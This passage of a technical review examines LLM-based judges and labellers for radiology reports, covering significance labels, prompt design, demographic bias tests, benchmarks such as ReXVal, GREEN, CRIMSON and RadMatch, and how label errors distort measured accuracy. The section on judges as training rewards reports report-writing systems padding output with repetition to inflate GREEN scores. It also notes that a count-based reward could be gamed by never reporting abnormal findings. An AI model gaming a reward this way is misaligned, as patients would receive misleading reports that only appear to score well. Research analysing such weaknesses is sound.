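Training made Qwen3-8B much less prone to over-calling, but it also missed more errors. MedGemma-4B improved on both halves with one pass. The researchers say the trained models surpass medical models several times their size. They do balance the two halves better, but LingShu-32B's one-pass average of 81.8% is higher than the best trained model's 78.5%. The trained models also miss between 14% and 34% of significant errors, which would be too many for a safety check.

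The training pairs aren't fully independent of the test pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first studied ReEvalMed's test pairs to describe each kind of change, then wrote the training pairs from those descriptions. It was instructed not to copy the test pairs, but heavy rewording could still tend to go with harmless changes in both sets. The researchers also tested the trained models on 50 pairs from Open-i, a different collection, but those were so easy that several methods scored 100%.

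### Negation

Deleting "no" from "no evidence of fracture" reverses the meaning but barely changes scores based on word overlap. Language models handle plain negation better, and in *Beyond Scalar Scores* they recognised changes in negation more often than subtler changes in terminology or imaging method.

The evidence on negation is limited because ReEvalMed has only ten harmful and ten harmless pairs for it. Even a model that caught all ten harmful changes could plausibly miss up to 30% of such errors in a larger sample. Good test cases are also hard to write. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write a harmless change of negation for the training data, it once only replaced "In comparison with" with "Compared with".

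Some of the benchmark's other sentences would suit a harder test. "No interval change in pleural effusion" contains the word "no", but the patient has an effusion. "No evidence of larger pleural effusions" does not rule out small ones. A labeller that applied "no" to everything after it would record no effusion in either patient. The first sentence is also hard to label for significance, because the effusion is present but unchanged, so many schemes would give it a low level.

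### Definitions and examples in the prompt

Defining in the prompt exactly what counts as significant can improve labels a great deal. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* on 400 abdominal CT reports from MIMIC-III, the intensive care dataset that Talati and colleagues also used. Two radiologists applied the American College of Radiology's first two categories to mark findings that doctors needed to hear about within hours, and sorted them by body system.

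GPT-4 labelled the reports with two prompts. The short prompt defined actionable findings as those that needed to be communicated within hours, and excluded findings that had not changed significantly. The longer prompt added the radiologists' own lists of findings to count, such as bowel obstruction, abscess and deep vein thrombosis.

| Body system | Actionable according to radiologists | Found: short prompt | Found: with lists | False labels: short prompt | False labels: with lists |
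|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digestive | 81 | 67 | 80 | 81 | 51 |
| Urinary and reproductive | 19 | 18 | 19 | 29 | 11 |
| Bones and muscles | 20 | 13 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Blood vessels | 25 | 23 | 25 | 26 | 5 |
| Total | 145 | 121 | 144 | 154 | 76 |

The lists cut missed labels from 24 to 1 and halved the false ones, but about a third of the labels GPT-4 assigned with the lists were still false. The two radiologists had agreed only moderately before settling their differences, with an accuracy of 0.84 between them. They disagreed mostly where the text gave no clear cut-off, for example on whether fluid in the abdomen counted as "large volume".

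GPT-4 also applied the lists when a report used different wording. It correctly matched one report of a swollen kidney and something blocking the ureter to "obstructions in the urinary tract".

A second experiment, on 200 head CT reports, shows that a model can score low because it uses a different definition, not because it lacks knowledge. With a short prompt, GPT-4 found a "foreign body" in only 7 of the 44 reports that had one, because it didn't count surgical coils and clips. When the prompt defined the term, it found 42. With the short prompt, it also labelled "mass effect", the pressure a bleed puts on nearby brain tissue, as a mass.

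Rewording a prompt without changing its content matters much less. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score reports from several kinds of scan against radiologists' reports. They then reworded the prompt, reordered its instructions and shortened it. Kendall's tau-b with expert scores was 0.45 for the original prompt and 0.45 to 0.46 for the variants, a difference well within the margin of error.

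Changing the prompt's content had larger and less predictable effects. GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with experts on chest X-ray reports was 0.37 when the prompt asked directly for a score, but only 0.08 when the model had to calculate the score from a weighted formula. Ten randomly chosen examples raised agreement on the mixed set of scans from 0.45 to 0.49. Four hand-picked examples lowered it to 0.41, but raised agreement on chest X-rays from 0.36 to 0.44. A researcher who refines a definition or adds examples therefore needs to test the new prompt on labelled reports of the kind it will be used on.

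### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason before answering usually doesn't help with clinical text, even though it seems well suited to judging significance. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, prompting them either for the answer alone or for step-by-step reasoning first. Reasoning lowered the average score of 82 models, and weaker models lost more than stronger ones. GPT-4o dropped from 44.2 to 40.7. The 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points.

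The comparison covered diagnosis, extraction and summarising but didn't single out clinical significance, so applying its result to significance labels is an extrapolation. A clinical expert who reviewed the reasoning found cases where the model had treated a past condition as current. In a significance label, the same mistake would turn a known, stable finding into an alert. Numbers, units and abbreviations, which are common in radiology reports, also appeared more often in reasoning that led to wrong answers.

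Bologna and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they tested judges on radiology reports. With several of the models, the user can set how much reasoning they do before answering. The table shows Kendall's tau-b between the judges' scores and expert scores for 444 pairs of reports.

| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
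| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | – | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | – | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The two Claude models lost more than half their agreement at the highest reasoning setting, while the other models changed less and in no consistent direction. Longer reasoning may have caused the drop by turning up more small discrepancies, which lowers the scores of reports that experts consider good, but Bologna and colleagues didn't test this. Their study used expert scores for overall quality, so it doesn't show whether more reasoning would also reduce agreement on a simple choice between normal and critical.

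An average can also change little while many individual answers change. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) describes a system that chooses a template for each report, which is a different task from judging significance. On 111 reports, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to medium corrected 8 choices and made 6 correct ones wrong, so the total correct rose by only 2 although 14 choices changed between right and wrong.

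### Repeating the same prompt

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it normally picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Kim and colleagues ran two prompts on each of 40 CT reports, five times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, producing 2,400 answers. They counted how often an answer differed from the most common one for that report and prompt.

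At temperature 1, between 4% and 12% of answers differed, depending on the task and prompt, and between 4% and 8% were in the wrong format. At temperature 0, between 0% and 3% differed and none were in the wrong format. These percentages are rough because each comes from only 100 answers on 20 reports.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. Kim and colleagues ran their main experiment at temperature 0, and the short prompt produced 154 false labels. A majority vote over several runs would have reproduced nearly all of them, because the model consistently applied the wrong definition. Repeated runs are more useful for finding borderline reports and for measuring how often a label changes when nothing else does, which tests of bias need as a baseline.

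### Changing who the patient is

To test for bias, researchers give a model the same case twice and change only the description of the patient. Most such tests use emergency cases rather than radiology reports. In *EQUITRIAGE*, for example, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five models records from a Boston emergency department and asked them to rate patients on the five-level scale that American nurses use to decide who is seen first. For 9,346 patients, they made a second version of the case with the opposite gender and a matching first name.

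The models gave the two gender versions of a case different levels in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. Gemini-3-Flash did so in 11.7% of pairs but changed its answer only 0.4% of the time when an unchanged case was repeated, so randomness explains little of the difference. Other models need their own baseline, because a model that varies a lot between runs would produce many changed pairs even if gender had no effect.

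The direction of the changes matters more than their number. When DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the male and female versions different urgency levels, the female version got the less urgent one 2.15 times as often. For Gemini-3-Flash the ratio was 1.34, and two models were close to even. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer most often, but with only a slight bias against men. Changing the gender alone was enough to produce DeepSeek's bias, while Gemini showed bias only when the name changed too.

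DeepSeek gave different levels to otherwise identical patients, which a comparison of group averages could have missed because its levels matched actual hospital admissions about equally well for men and women. Removing name, age and gender from the prompt lowered Gemini's share of changed pairs to 0.5% and reduced its agreement with the nurses' levels by only 2.3%. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced agreement with the nurses for all five and increased the number of changed pairs for four.

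Young and Matthews also describe an audit by Omar and colleagues, which varied the patient's description in 32 ways across 1,000 emergency cases and found bias in every leading model it tested. In a third study they cite, of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, a model rated patients' conditions as less severe about 2.1% more often when the patients were presented as female.

Tests closer to radiology have found smaller effects. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) changed the race and sex in 286 published teaching cases and had three models make diagnoses from either a written description of the images or the images themselves. They concluded that the models are biased. They based this on statistically significant differences in 10 of 216 comparisons between racial groups and in 4 comparisons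 between the sexes.

These numbers are about what chance would produce. At the usual threshold, 5% of comparisons come out significant even if there is no difference, which is about 11 of the 216 comparisons by race and 4 of the 72 by sex. The researchers chose not to correct for this, to avoid missing real differences. Their finding that step-by-step prompts produced no significant differences is equally uncertain. The study measured whether the diagnosis was correct, so it could miss a model that names the right disease for everyone but treats it as less urgent in some patients.

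*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found effects that survived a correction for multiple comparisons. Three models assessed 705 dental X-rays with different race and sex labels attached. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a worse prognosis for patients labelled Black and a better one for patients labelled Asian than for patients labelled White. The largest average shift was less than 6% of one step on the scale, a net effect equivalent to moving fewer than 6 patients in 100 by one step. The models assessed images, so the size of the effect may differ for text reports.

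### Which uses of patient information are justified

A changed label isn't always a sign of bias. Nothing on Kim and colleagues' lists depends on race, but their list of urgent findings includes ectopic pregnancy and torsion of the testicle or ovary, so a patient's sex can legitimately affect how a model reads an unclear pelvic finding. Young and Matthews left out pregnancy-related cases and 22 other sex-linked ones for this reason.

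Age is harder to classify because it can be relevant to one finding and irrelevant to another. Allowing for age makes medical sense when CRIMSON rates calcium in the aorta, but old age would not justify rating a tension pneumothorax as less urgent. The indication is almost always relevant, but it can also include remarks about a patient's drug use or housing.

One way to settle such cases is to check the changed labels against what happened to the patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit of emergency triage that did this. Mentioning a patient's age, homelessness, psychiatric history, substance use or frequent visits led to harmful changes in priority, while mentioning race, language or insurance did not. Doctors have good reasons to consider age, but mentioning it can still cause harm, which suggests that hiding it or always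 including it is too crude.

For radiology reports, a researcher could write down the correct label for both versions of each case before running the model. A panel could decide, for example, that changing the patient's age from 25 to 75 should lower the rating of a calcified aorta but not change the rating of a pneumothorax. A label that changed contrary to the panel's decision would count as bias, and a label that stayed the same when it should have changed would also count as an error. The researcher would lose little by removing names, race and insurance from such a test, because no rule for the correct label depends on them.

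### Longer texts and the judge's own writing

Researchers worry that LLM judges give higher marks to longer texts and to texts they wrote themselves. Few radiology studies have tested either bias directly, but some experiments with planted errors provide indirect evidence about both.

Bologna and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to add one to three false findings to a report, or to remove one to three true ones. Several models then counted the errors. GPT-4.1 showed no clear advantage on the errors it had introduced. This is only weak evidence against self-preference, because finding an error in a text is different from preferring the text's style. A better test would have a judge choose between its own report and another model's, and would compare its choices with those of radiologists who didn't know which model wrote which report.

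In the same experiment, the judges found most of the false findings but undercounted omissions when more than one finding was missing. With GPT-4.1-mini and one established prompt, the correlation with the true number of errors was 0.91 for additions and 0.75 for omissions. This suggests that judges don't simply reward length, since such a judge would penalise a long report with invented findings more reliably than a short report that leaves out real ones.

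Harmless additions can also count against a report. In ReEvalMed, some altered copies contain extra details that don't affect care. CRIMSON accepted only half of these, while the MedGemma-4B model trained for two passes accepted all of them. Neither experiment isolates the effect of length, because an added finding also changes the content. To isolate it, a researcher could add normal findings to one of two equally good reports, confirm with radiologists that the two are still equally good, and check whether the judge now favours the longer one.

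## Benchmarks of models judging which report errors matter

A judge of AI-written radiology reports usually compares each one with a radiologist's report on the same scan. It lists the differences and decides which would change the patient's care. Suppose the radiologist wrote "Right lower lobe pneumonia. Small left pleural effusion" and the AI system wrote "Left lower lobe pneumonia. Small left pleural effusion. Mild degenerative change in the spine." The AI-written report has two errors, the wrong side for the pneumonia and an invented spine finding. Most radiologists would call only the wrong side significant, so a good judge should count one significant error.

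Researchers test a judge by comparing its error counts or scores with radiologists' error counts for the same reports. They usually measure agreement with Kendall's tau-b.

### ReXVal and GREEN

Yu and colleagues released ReXVal in 2023, and later teams have used it to test most of the judges described here. It contains 50 chest X-ray reports written by radiologists, taken from MIMIC-CXR and each paired with four candidate reports. Six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in all 200 candidates, sorted the errors into six types and marked each one as clinically significant or insignificant. On average, they found 1.64 errors per candidate and rated 1.17 of them (71%) significant.

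The candidates are real reports on other patients, not AI-written ones. Four automatic similarity measures each picked the report that scored best against the radiologist's report. AI systems also make errors that no radiologist's report would contain. For example, Corbière and colleagues found a CT model that reported a hysterectomy in 86% of cases where the radiologist's report described a prostate.

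Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, built a judge around the same six types of error: an invented finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the radiologist didn't make, and a missing comparison that the radiologist did make. The judge also counts the findings that match, and the score is:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

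A report with three matched findings and one significant error scores 0.75, however many insignificant errors it has. A report with no matched findings scores 0.

GREEN, a smaller open model, learned which errors count as significant from GPT-4, which labelled 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports as its training data. In the held-out test pairs, GPT-4 found an average of 3.1 significant errors and only 0.15 insignificant ones per pair, so it rated about 95% of errors significant. Some of these pairs were random mismatches, which contain more serious errors than usual. Still, with so few insignificant errors in its training data, GREEN had little chance to learn to tell the two kinds apart.

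On ReXVal, GREEN's total error count reached a tau-b of 0.79 with the radiologists' total count, compared with 0.81 among the radiologists. Ostmeier and colleagues point out that a total count doesn't separate significant errors from insignificant ones. When they compared counts of significant errors alone, two radiologists' counts for the same report differed by 0.83 on average, and GREEN's count differed from a radiologist's by 1.02. Both differences are large for reports that average 1.17 significant errors.

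In *From Revisions to Insights*, GPT-4 also found significantly more errors in the ReXVal reports than the radiologists did, and it labeled more errors clinically significant. Its counts still correlated moderately with theirs, at about 0.58.

### CRIMSON's validation

Baharoon and colleagues tested CRIMSON, which weights each finding by its significance, in three ways. On ReXVal, they used only the significant errors and reported each of the four sets of 50 candidate reports separately. Tau-b ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 for CRIMSON and from 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN. CRIMSON scored higher on two sets and lower on the other two, but the sets are too small for any of these differences to be clear.

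Weighting each error by its significance, instead of only counting errors, raised CRIMSON's tau-b from 0.72–0.74 to 0.77–0.80. GREEN's plain error count reached 0.71–0.80 on the same sets, so even with the weights CRIMSON was not clearly ahead of this simpler judge.

The second test, RadJudge, has 30 pass-fail cases in ten categories. Each case has several candidate reports, and a judge passes if it ranks them in the order that three cardiothoracic radiologists agreed on. CRIMSON passed all 30. GREEN came next with 10, and no other method passed more than 8.

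This result is weaker than it looks because the team that built CRIMSON also wrote the cases, and the categories follow CRIMSON's design. One category tests whether a judge allows for the patient's age and the reason for the scan, information that GREEN never receives. Another tests whether a judge gives no credit for normal findings, a policy that RadMatch rejects when a normal finding answers the doctor's question. RadJudge therefore mainly shows that CRIMSON follows its own rules and that three radiologists accept the results in cases chosen to illustrate those rules.

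The third test is more informative about individual labels. The three radiologists who marked the errors in RadPref also rated how serious each one was. CRIMSON, running on GPT-5.2, matched the radiologist's rating for 82%, 81% and 75% of the errors, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, which can still change a two-class label. These percentages cover only errors that both the radiologist and CRIMSON found.

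### RadMatch's validation

Corbière and colleagues tested RadMatch on three chest X-ray benchmarks (ReXVal, RadPref and RadEvalExpert) and on their own CT benchmark, MetricEval-BodyCT, in which radiologists marked planted errors. They compared RadMatch, which extracts, matches and grades the findings in three stages, with a single prompt that gave the same model, Gemma 4 31B, both reports and asked for the number of significant errors. The table shows each method's tau-b correlation with the radiologists' counts.

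| | ReXVal: all errors | MetricEval-BodyCT: all errors | MetricEval-BodyCT: significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Single prompt | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Number of words in the candidate | 0.59 | 0.02 | – |

The 0.79 on ReXVal includes insignificant errors, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.45 on CT. For significant errors alone, RadMatch reached 0.75 on ReXVal. The drop to 0.45 on CT is still large, but CT reports are longer and the radiologists agreed much less about them.

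Scores on ReXVal may partly reflect report length. A program that only counts the words in each candidate (bottom row) reaches 0.59 there, close to GREEN and CRIMSON, presumably because a longer report has more findings to get wrong. The candidates in MetricEval-BodyCT were kept similar in length and style, and word count was useless there. GREEN and CRIMSON also scored lower on that benchmark, although both were at a disadvantage because they were built for chest X-rays. RadMatch had an advantage because the same researchers built both it and the benchmark.

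The single prompt did about as well as the three stages on most measures. It was slightly ahead on RadEvalExpert (0.56 against 0.52), slightly behind on RadPref's total errors (0.76 against 0.78), and clearly ahead on total errors in CT reports. The benefit of the three stages is that a radiologist can check the result, because every counted error can be traced to a pair of findings.

Changing the model made little difference either. Six of the eight models tested as RadMatch's judge scored 0.79 to 0.82 on ReXVal, and seven scored 0.40 to 0.48 on the significant CT errors. GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, tied on ReXVal with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that runs on local hardware, and led on no other benchmark. Only MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, did badly, scoring 0.17 on CT because its output often failed the format checks. RadMatch's written rules define much of what counts as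 significant, so a stronger model may have little room to do better.

### What a correlation with error counts hides

Three radiologists also checked RadMatch's individual decisions. Each reviewed 20 studies, 60 in total, and confirmed or corrected every match and error label. Most of the studies were CT scans, and the candidate reports included some written by AI. The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of the matches and agreed that 93.6% of the errors RadMatch had counted were errors of some kind.

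The radiologists disagreed with RadMatch more often about significance. Of the 100 errors that RadMatch had labelled significant, they kept 75 as significant, changed 21 to insignificant and judged that 4 were not errors. They also raised 10 insignificant errors to significant and added 3 significant errors that RadMatch had missed. If their corrections are right, RadMatch's "significant" label has a precision of 75% and a sensitivity of 85% (75 of 88), so RadMatch over-calls significance more often than it under-calls it.

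These figures probably overstate RadMatch's reliability, because the radiologists saw each label before they judged it. Only one radiologist reviewed each study, so the audit also can't show how many of the 25 lowered labels a second radiologist would have kept.

In the audit, RadMatch's labeling errors partly cancelled out in the total count. RadMatch found 100 significant errors, only 12 more than the radiologists, but matching the radiologists' labels took 38 changes, 25 that lowered the count and 13 that raised it. RadMatch's count was within one error of the corrected count in 88% of individual studies. That is good enough for comparing two report-writing systems over hundreds of scans, but an alert or a training label depends on each individual decision.

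Tau-b also does not measure differences in cut point, so the next table compares the average number of errors the radiologists and the two methods counted per report.

| Benchmark | Radiologists: all errors | Radiologists: significant | Single prompt: significant | RadMatch: significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 1.64 | 1.17 | 1.69 | 1.17 |
| RadPref | 2.64 | 1.36 | 2.29 | 1.40 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 2.64 | 0.77 | 2.40 | 1.15 |
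| RadEvalExpert | 4.67 | 3.94 | 3.43 | 2.18 |

The single prompt asked for significant errors, but in the first three benchmarks it produced counts close to the radiologists' counts of all errors. On CT it counted three times as many significant errors as they did, yet its tau-b with their significant errors was 0.42, nearly the same as RadMatch's. Its counts correlated just as closely with the radiologists' insignificant errors (0.46), while RadMatch's correlated with them much less (0.17). Only RadMatch separated significant errors from the rest with any success, a difference that tau-b with significant errors alone does not show.

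RadMatch's own cut point for significance isn't stable either. Its count of significant errors was about 50% higher than the radiologists' on CT and 45% lower on RadEvalExpert, so no single correction would fix both. Its error counts also depend on which model is the judge. RadMatch counted 2.91 errors of all kinds per CT report with GPT-4.1 and 2.20 with GPT-6 Astra. A researcher who changed the judge between two experiments could mistake that difference for an improvement in the reports.

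Finally, some of the correlation comes from differences between patients. A scan with many findings leads to many errors in every report on it, so a judge gets credit for detecting that a case is complicated. RadMatch led CRIMSON by 0.27 on RadEvalExpert's significant errors when the comparison included reports on different scans, but by 0.10 when it covered only reports on the same scan.

### A judge that missed critical errors

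GPT-4o grades the answers in *BrainTRACE*. When checked against two neuroradiologists on 60 reasoning steps, it raised no false alarms (specificity 1.00) but caught only about half of the critical errors (sensitivity 0.48 and 0.54).

The sample is small, and its 60 steps aren't independent because they come from ten tumour cases with six steps each. Even if they were independent, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.65, given the measured 0.48. A judge that raised no false alarms on about 30 error-free steps could still raise them on one in ten such steps in general. The result still makes it very unlikely that this judge finds most critical errors.

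The instructions may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o received the question, the AI system's answer, a reference answer and a list of required facts and failure conditions, but not the radiologist's report. It recorded contradictions, such as the wrong side or direction of change, as critical errors, and omissions separately as missing facts. A neuroradiologist might well consider an omitted tumour critical. The threshold for a critical error is also higher than the one for RadMatch's "significant" class, which includes any finding that needs follow-up.

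A second check suggests that the judge, GPT-4o, may favour models from its own developer. GPT-4o passed 32.7% of 52 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each passed 15.4%. The three judges agreed more closely on answers from a Claude model and a Gemini model. The gap on the GPT-5.4 answers is nine answers, and no neuroradiologist decided which judge was right about them, but it is more direct evidence of favouritism than the experiments with planted errors provide.

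### Finding errors without a reference report

A hospital checking its own radiologists' reports has no second report to compare them with, so the model has to detect errors from the text alone. Two 2026 studies of this task reached very different results.

*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on 1,024 reports, made by planting one error in each of four copies of 256 CT, MRI and X-ray reports. Two radiologists checked that each error was plausible and could have clinical consequences. The models received a standard prompt with no worked examples or medical context. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. The table combines the published rates for the three types of scan.

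| Planted error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | A lesion in the right frontal lobe is now in the left | 68% | 52% |
| Impossible finding | Normal calcifications in the brain become "metal calcifications" | 41% | 31% |
| Contradiction | A stable cancer becomes "progressive", against the findings | 79% | 67% |
| Wrong recommendation | A normal scan leads to a request for an urgent CT angiogram | 78% | 66% |

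The impossible findings lower the average most, and without them GPT-4.1 detected 75% of the errors. They are also the errors least likely to harm anyone. The researchers note that any radiologist would immediately recognise "metal calcification" as nonsense, so although missing it is poor proofreading, a doctor is unlikely to act on the error. Some wrong locations may also be impossible to find, because a lesion placed on the wrong side can be detected from the text only if the report mentions the side twice.

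The study can't show how useful the models would be, because every report contained an error and a model that flagged every report would score 100%. It tested only two models, both already more than a year old, with one untuned prompt. That is too little evidence for the fundamental limit of language models that Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues see in the results.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, used 95,582 real reports from a Chinese hospital. Two senior radiologists read all of them and found at least one error in 4.6%. Qwen3, an open general-purpose model, flagged 99% of the reports with errors. About 500 of its flags were false alarms, and the other 90% were right. On 300 reports with errors, it found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, compared with 45% to 67% for three other radiologists. At a second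 hospital, with 44,839 reports, the model's balanced accuracy (its average detection rate over the classes) was 0.94, compared with 0.98 at the first.

The sample is far larger than any other in this field, and it includes error-free reports in their natural proportion. However, Wang and colleagues counted a different kind of error, only those a reader can see in the text, such as a finding missing from the conclusion, a swapped side, a typing mistake, a wrong unit or a misnumbered list. They did not grade severity, so a misnumbered conclusion counts as much as a missed fracture. The model did best on mechanical errors. When it reported a contradiction between findings and conclusion, which is more likely to affect the patient, it was right 75% of the time. The study also excluded emergency scans, where critical findings are common.

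| | Model reads | Errors it should find | Does it judge significance? | Error-free cases in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN, CRIMSON, RadMatch | Two reports on the same scan | Differences from the radiologist's report | Yes | A few |
| *BrainTRACE* | An answer and a list of required facts | Contradictions that invalidate the answer | Yes | About half |
| Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues | One report | One planted error, meant to be clinically relevant | No | None |
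| Wang and colleagues | One report | Errors visible in the text, however minor | No | 95% |

The two detection studies are consistent, because a model can proofread very well and still miss errors that require medical knowledge. Performance also depends heavily on having a reference report. GPT-4.1 missed a third of the planted errors when it had only one report, but as RadMatch's judge, where it could compare two, it reached a tau-b of 0.79 on ReXVal. Neither detection study tested whether a model can identify which of the errors it finds are dangerous.

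### Judges as training rewards

Researchers can also use a judge's scores to train the system that writes the reports. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with GREEN in *CheXalign* because feedback from radiologists is too expensive to collect on a large scale. They had CheXagent, an AI system that writes chest X-ray reports, produce four reports for each of 80,000 examinations, and GREEN scored each report against the radiologist's. They then trained CheXagent to make the highest-scoring of the four reports more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

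With most of the training methods Corbière and colleagues tried, higher GREEN scores came with longer reports. They say the reports became up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition. GREEN's formula allows repetition to raise the score. For example, a report that states two findings correctly and omits one significant finding scores 2/3, or 0.67. If it states the two correct findings twice and the judge counts four matches, the score rises to 4/5, or 0.80, although the same finding is still missing. Corbière and colleagues confirmed the effect by repeating the text of each ReXVal candidate report, which raised the average GREEN score by 0.08.

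Hein and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the GREEN score of any report longer than the radiologist's by the ratio of the two lengths. A report with a score of 0.80 and twice the radiologist's word count would then get 0.40. A short report can still be padded with repetition up to the length of the radiologist's without penalty. The correction also penalises reports that are longer for good reasons.

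The best version trained with automatic judges achieved the highest CheXbert scores published for MIMIC-CXR at the time, so the training made it better at stating which conditions were present. These scores don't show whether it made fewer dangerous errors.

RadMatch resists padding better because it counts only errors and matches a repeated finding to the same finding in the radiologist's report. Repeating the ReXVal candidates changed its average count by only 0.02. But this was tested only on finished reports, not by training a system to reduce the count, which might reveal other weaknesses, such as rewarding reports that say too little. In 38 of 41 comparisons on CT, the AI system had a significantly higher error count than a fixed template that describes every scan as normal. A system trained only to reduce the count could score better than most current CT models by never reporting anything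 abnormal.

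## How wrong labels distort results: theory and simulation

Errors in a reference standard distort the measured accuracy of any AI system tested against it. Suppose a system reads scans perfectly. Researchers test it on 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a critical finding, and a language model makes the reference labels from the written reports. The language model recognises all 100 critical scans but has a specificity of 95%, so it also labels 45 of the other 900 scans as critical. The reference standard now has 145 scans labelled critical, and the system flags 100 of them. Its apparent sensitivity is 100/145, or 69%, although it missed nothing. With a label specificity of 90%, the language model mislabels 90 scans and the system's apparent sensitivity falls to 100/190, or 53%.

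Apparent specificity stays at 100% in both cases, because the system never flags a scan labelled non-critical. But it appears to miss many critical scans, so developers who believed that result might lower its threshold and add false alarms to a system that had none.

### The formulas

The general calculation needs the prevalence P, the labeller's sensitivity and specificity (Se_L and Sp_L), and the system's true sensitivity and specificity (Se_S and Sp_S). It also assumes that the labeller and the system make independent errors. This means the system is no more likely to miss a truly critical scan if the labeller missed it, and no more likely to raise a false alarm on a scan if the labeller did.

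The scans labelled critical consist of real critical scans that the labeller caught, a share P·Se_L of all scans, and mislabelled ones, a share (1 − P)(1 − Sp_L). The system flags the first group at the rate Se_S and the second at its false alarm rate, 1 − Sp_S. The same reasoning applies to scans labelled non-critical, which gives:

apparent sensitivity = [P·Se_L·Se_S + (1 − P)(1 − Sp_L)(1 − Sp_S)] / [P·Se_L + (1 − P)(1 − Sp_L)]

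apparent specificity = [(1 − P)·Sp_L·Sp_S + P(1 − Se_L)(1 − Se_S)] / [(1 − P)·Sp_L + P(1 − Se_L)]

*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives the same equations in terms of patient counts. For a perfect system, the first formula reduces to the precision of the labels. Precision depends heavily on prevalence, which is why the distortion does too.

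### The Emory simulation

In 2025, researchers at Emory University simulated the effect of wrong labels with 10,000 synthetic cases at several levels of prevalence. They varied sensitivity and specificity separately between 90% and 100%, both for the labeller and for the diagnostic systems under test. For each combination, they calculated the best and worst possible results and ran 5,000 random trials.

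In the random trials, observed performance was consistently below true performance, even when the range between best and worst case included the true value. When the condition was rare, small losses in label specificity greatly lowered observed sensitivity.

At 10% prevalence and 95% label specificity, the formula gives a perfect system an observed sensitivity of 69%, or 67% if the labeller's sensitivity is 90%, the lowest value the researchers simulated. The study's abstract wrongly gives about 53% for these conditions, which is the result for a label specificity of 90%.

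At high prevalence, wrong labels distort measured specificity more than measured sensitivity. The next table applies the formulas to a perfect system scored against a labeller whose sensitivity and specificity are both 95%.

| Prevalence | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 68% |

When nearly every patient has the finding, the few truly negative scans are mixed with positive scans that the labeller missed, and the system's correct detections on those missed scans are counted as false alarms. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, which also allows for mistakes in interpreting the tests, likewise found that as prevalence rises, the error in measured specificity grows steeply and the error in sensitivity shrinks.

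The Emory researchers recommend a strict prompt for rare findings and an inclusive one for common findings. This is good advice for reference labels, but for alerts a hospital may prefer an inclusive prompt even for rare findings, because a missed bleed is worse than an unnecessary call.

Labels of clinical significance can be much less accurate than even the least accurate labels in the simulation. At most 26% of the LEAVS system's "high" urgency labels could match those of any one annotator. If researchers used the LEAVS labels to test a system that agreed perfectly with that annotator, the system would appear to miss at least 74% of urgent findings.

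### Precision when critical reports are rare

Suppose a hospital's alerting model labels 10,000 reports, of which 200 (2%) are critical. Its sensitivity is 87%, about what GPT-4 achieved on Talati and colleagues' selected reports, and we assume its specificity is 97%. It catches 174 critical reports and wrongly flags 294 of the other 9,800, so only 174 of its 468 alerts (37%) are correct.

| Specificity | False alerts | Precision |
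|---|---|---|
| 97% | 294 | 37% |
| 99% | 98 | 64% |
| 99.5% | 49 | 78% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 95% |

Better sensitivity would hardly improve precision. If the model caught all 200 critical reports with a specificity of 97%, its precision would rise only to 40%.

Small tests can't distinguish the rows of this table. A model that raises no false alarms on 100 non-critical reports could still have a true specificity of about 97%. Showing that specificity is above 99.5% would take about 600 non-critical reports with no false alarms. Such reports are plentiful, so this part of a validation is easy.

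### When the labeller and the system make the same mistakes

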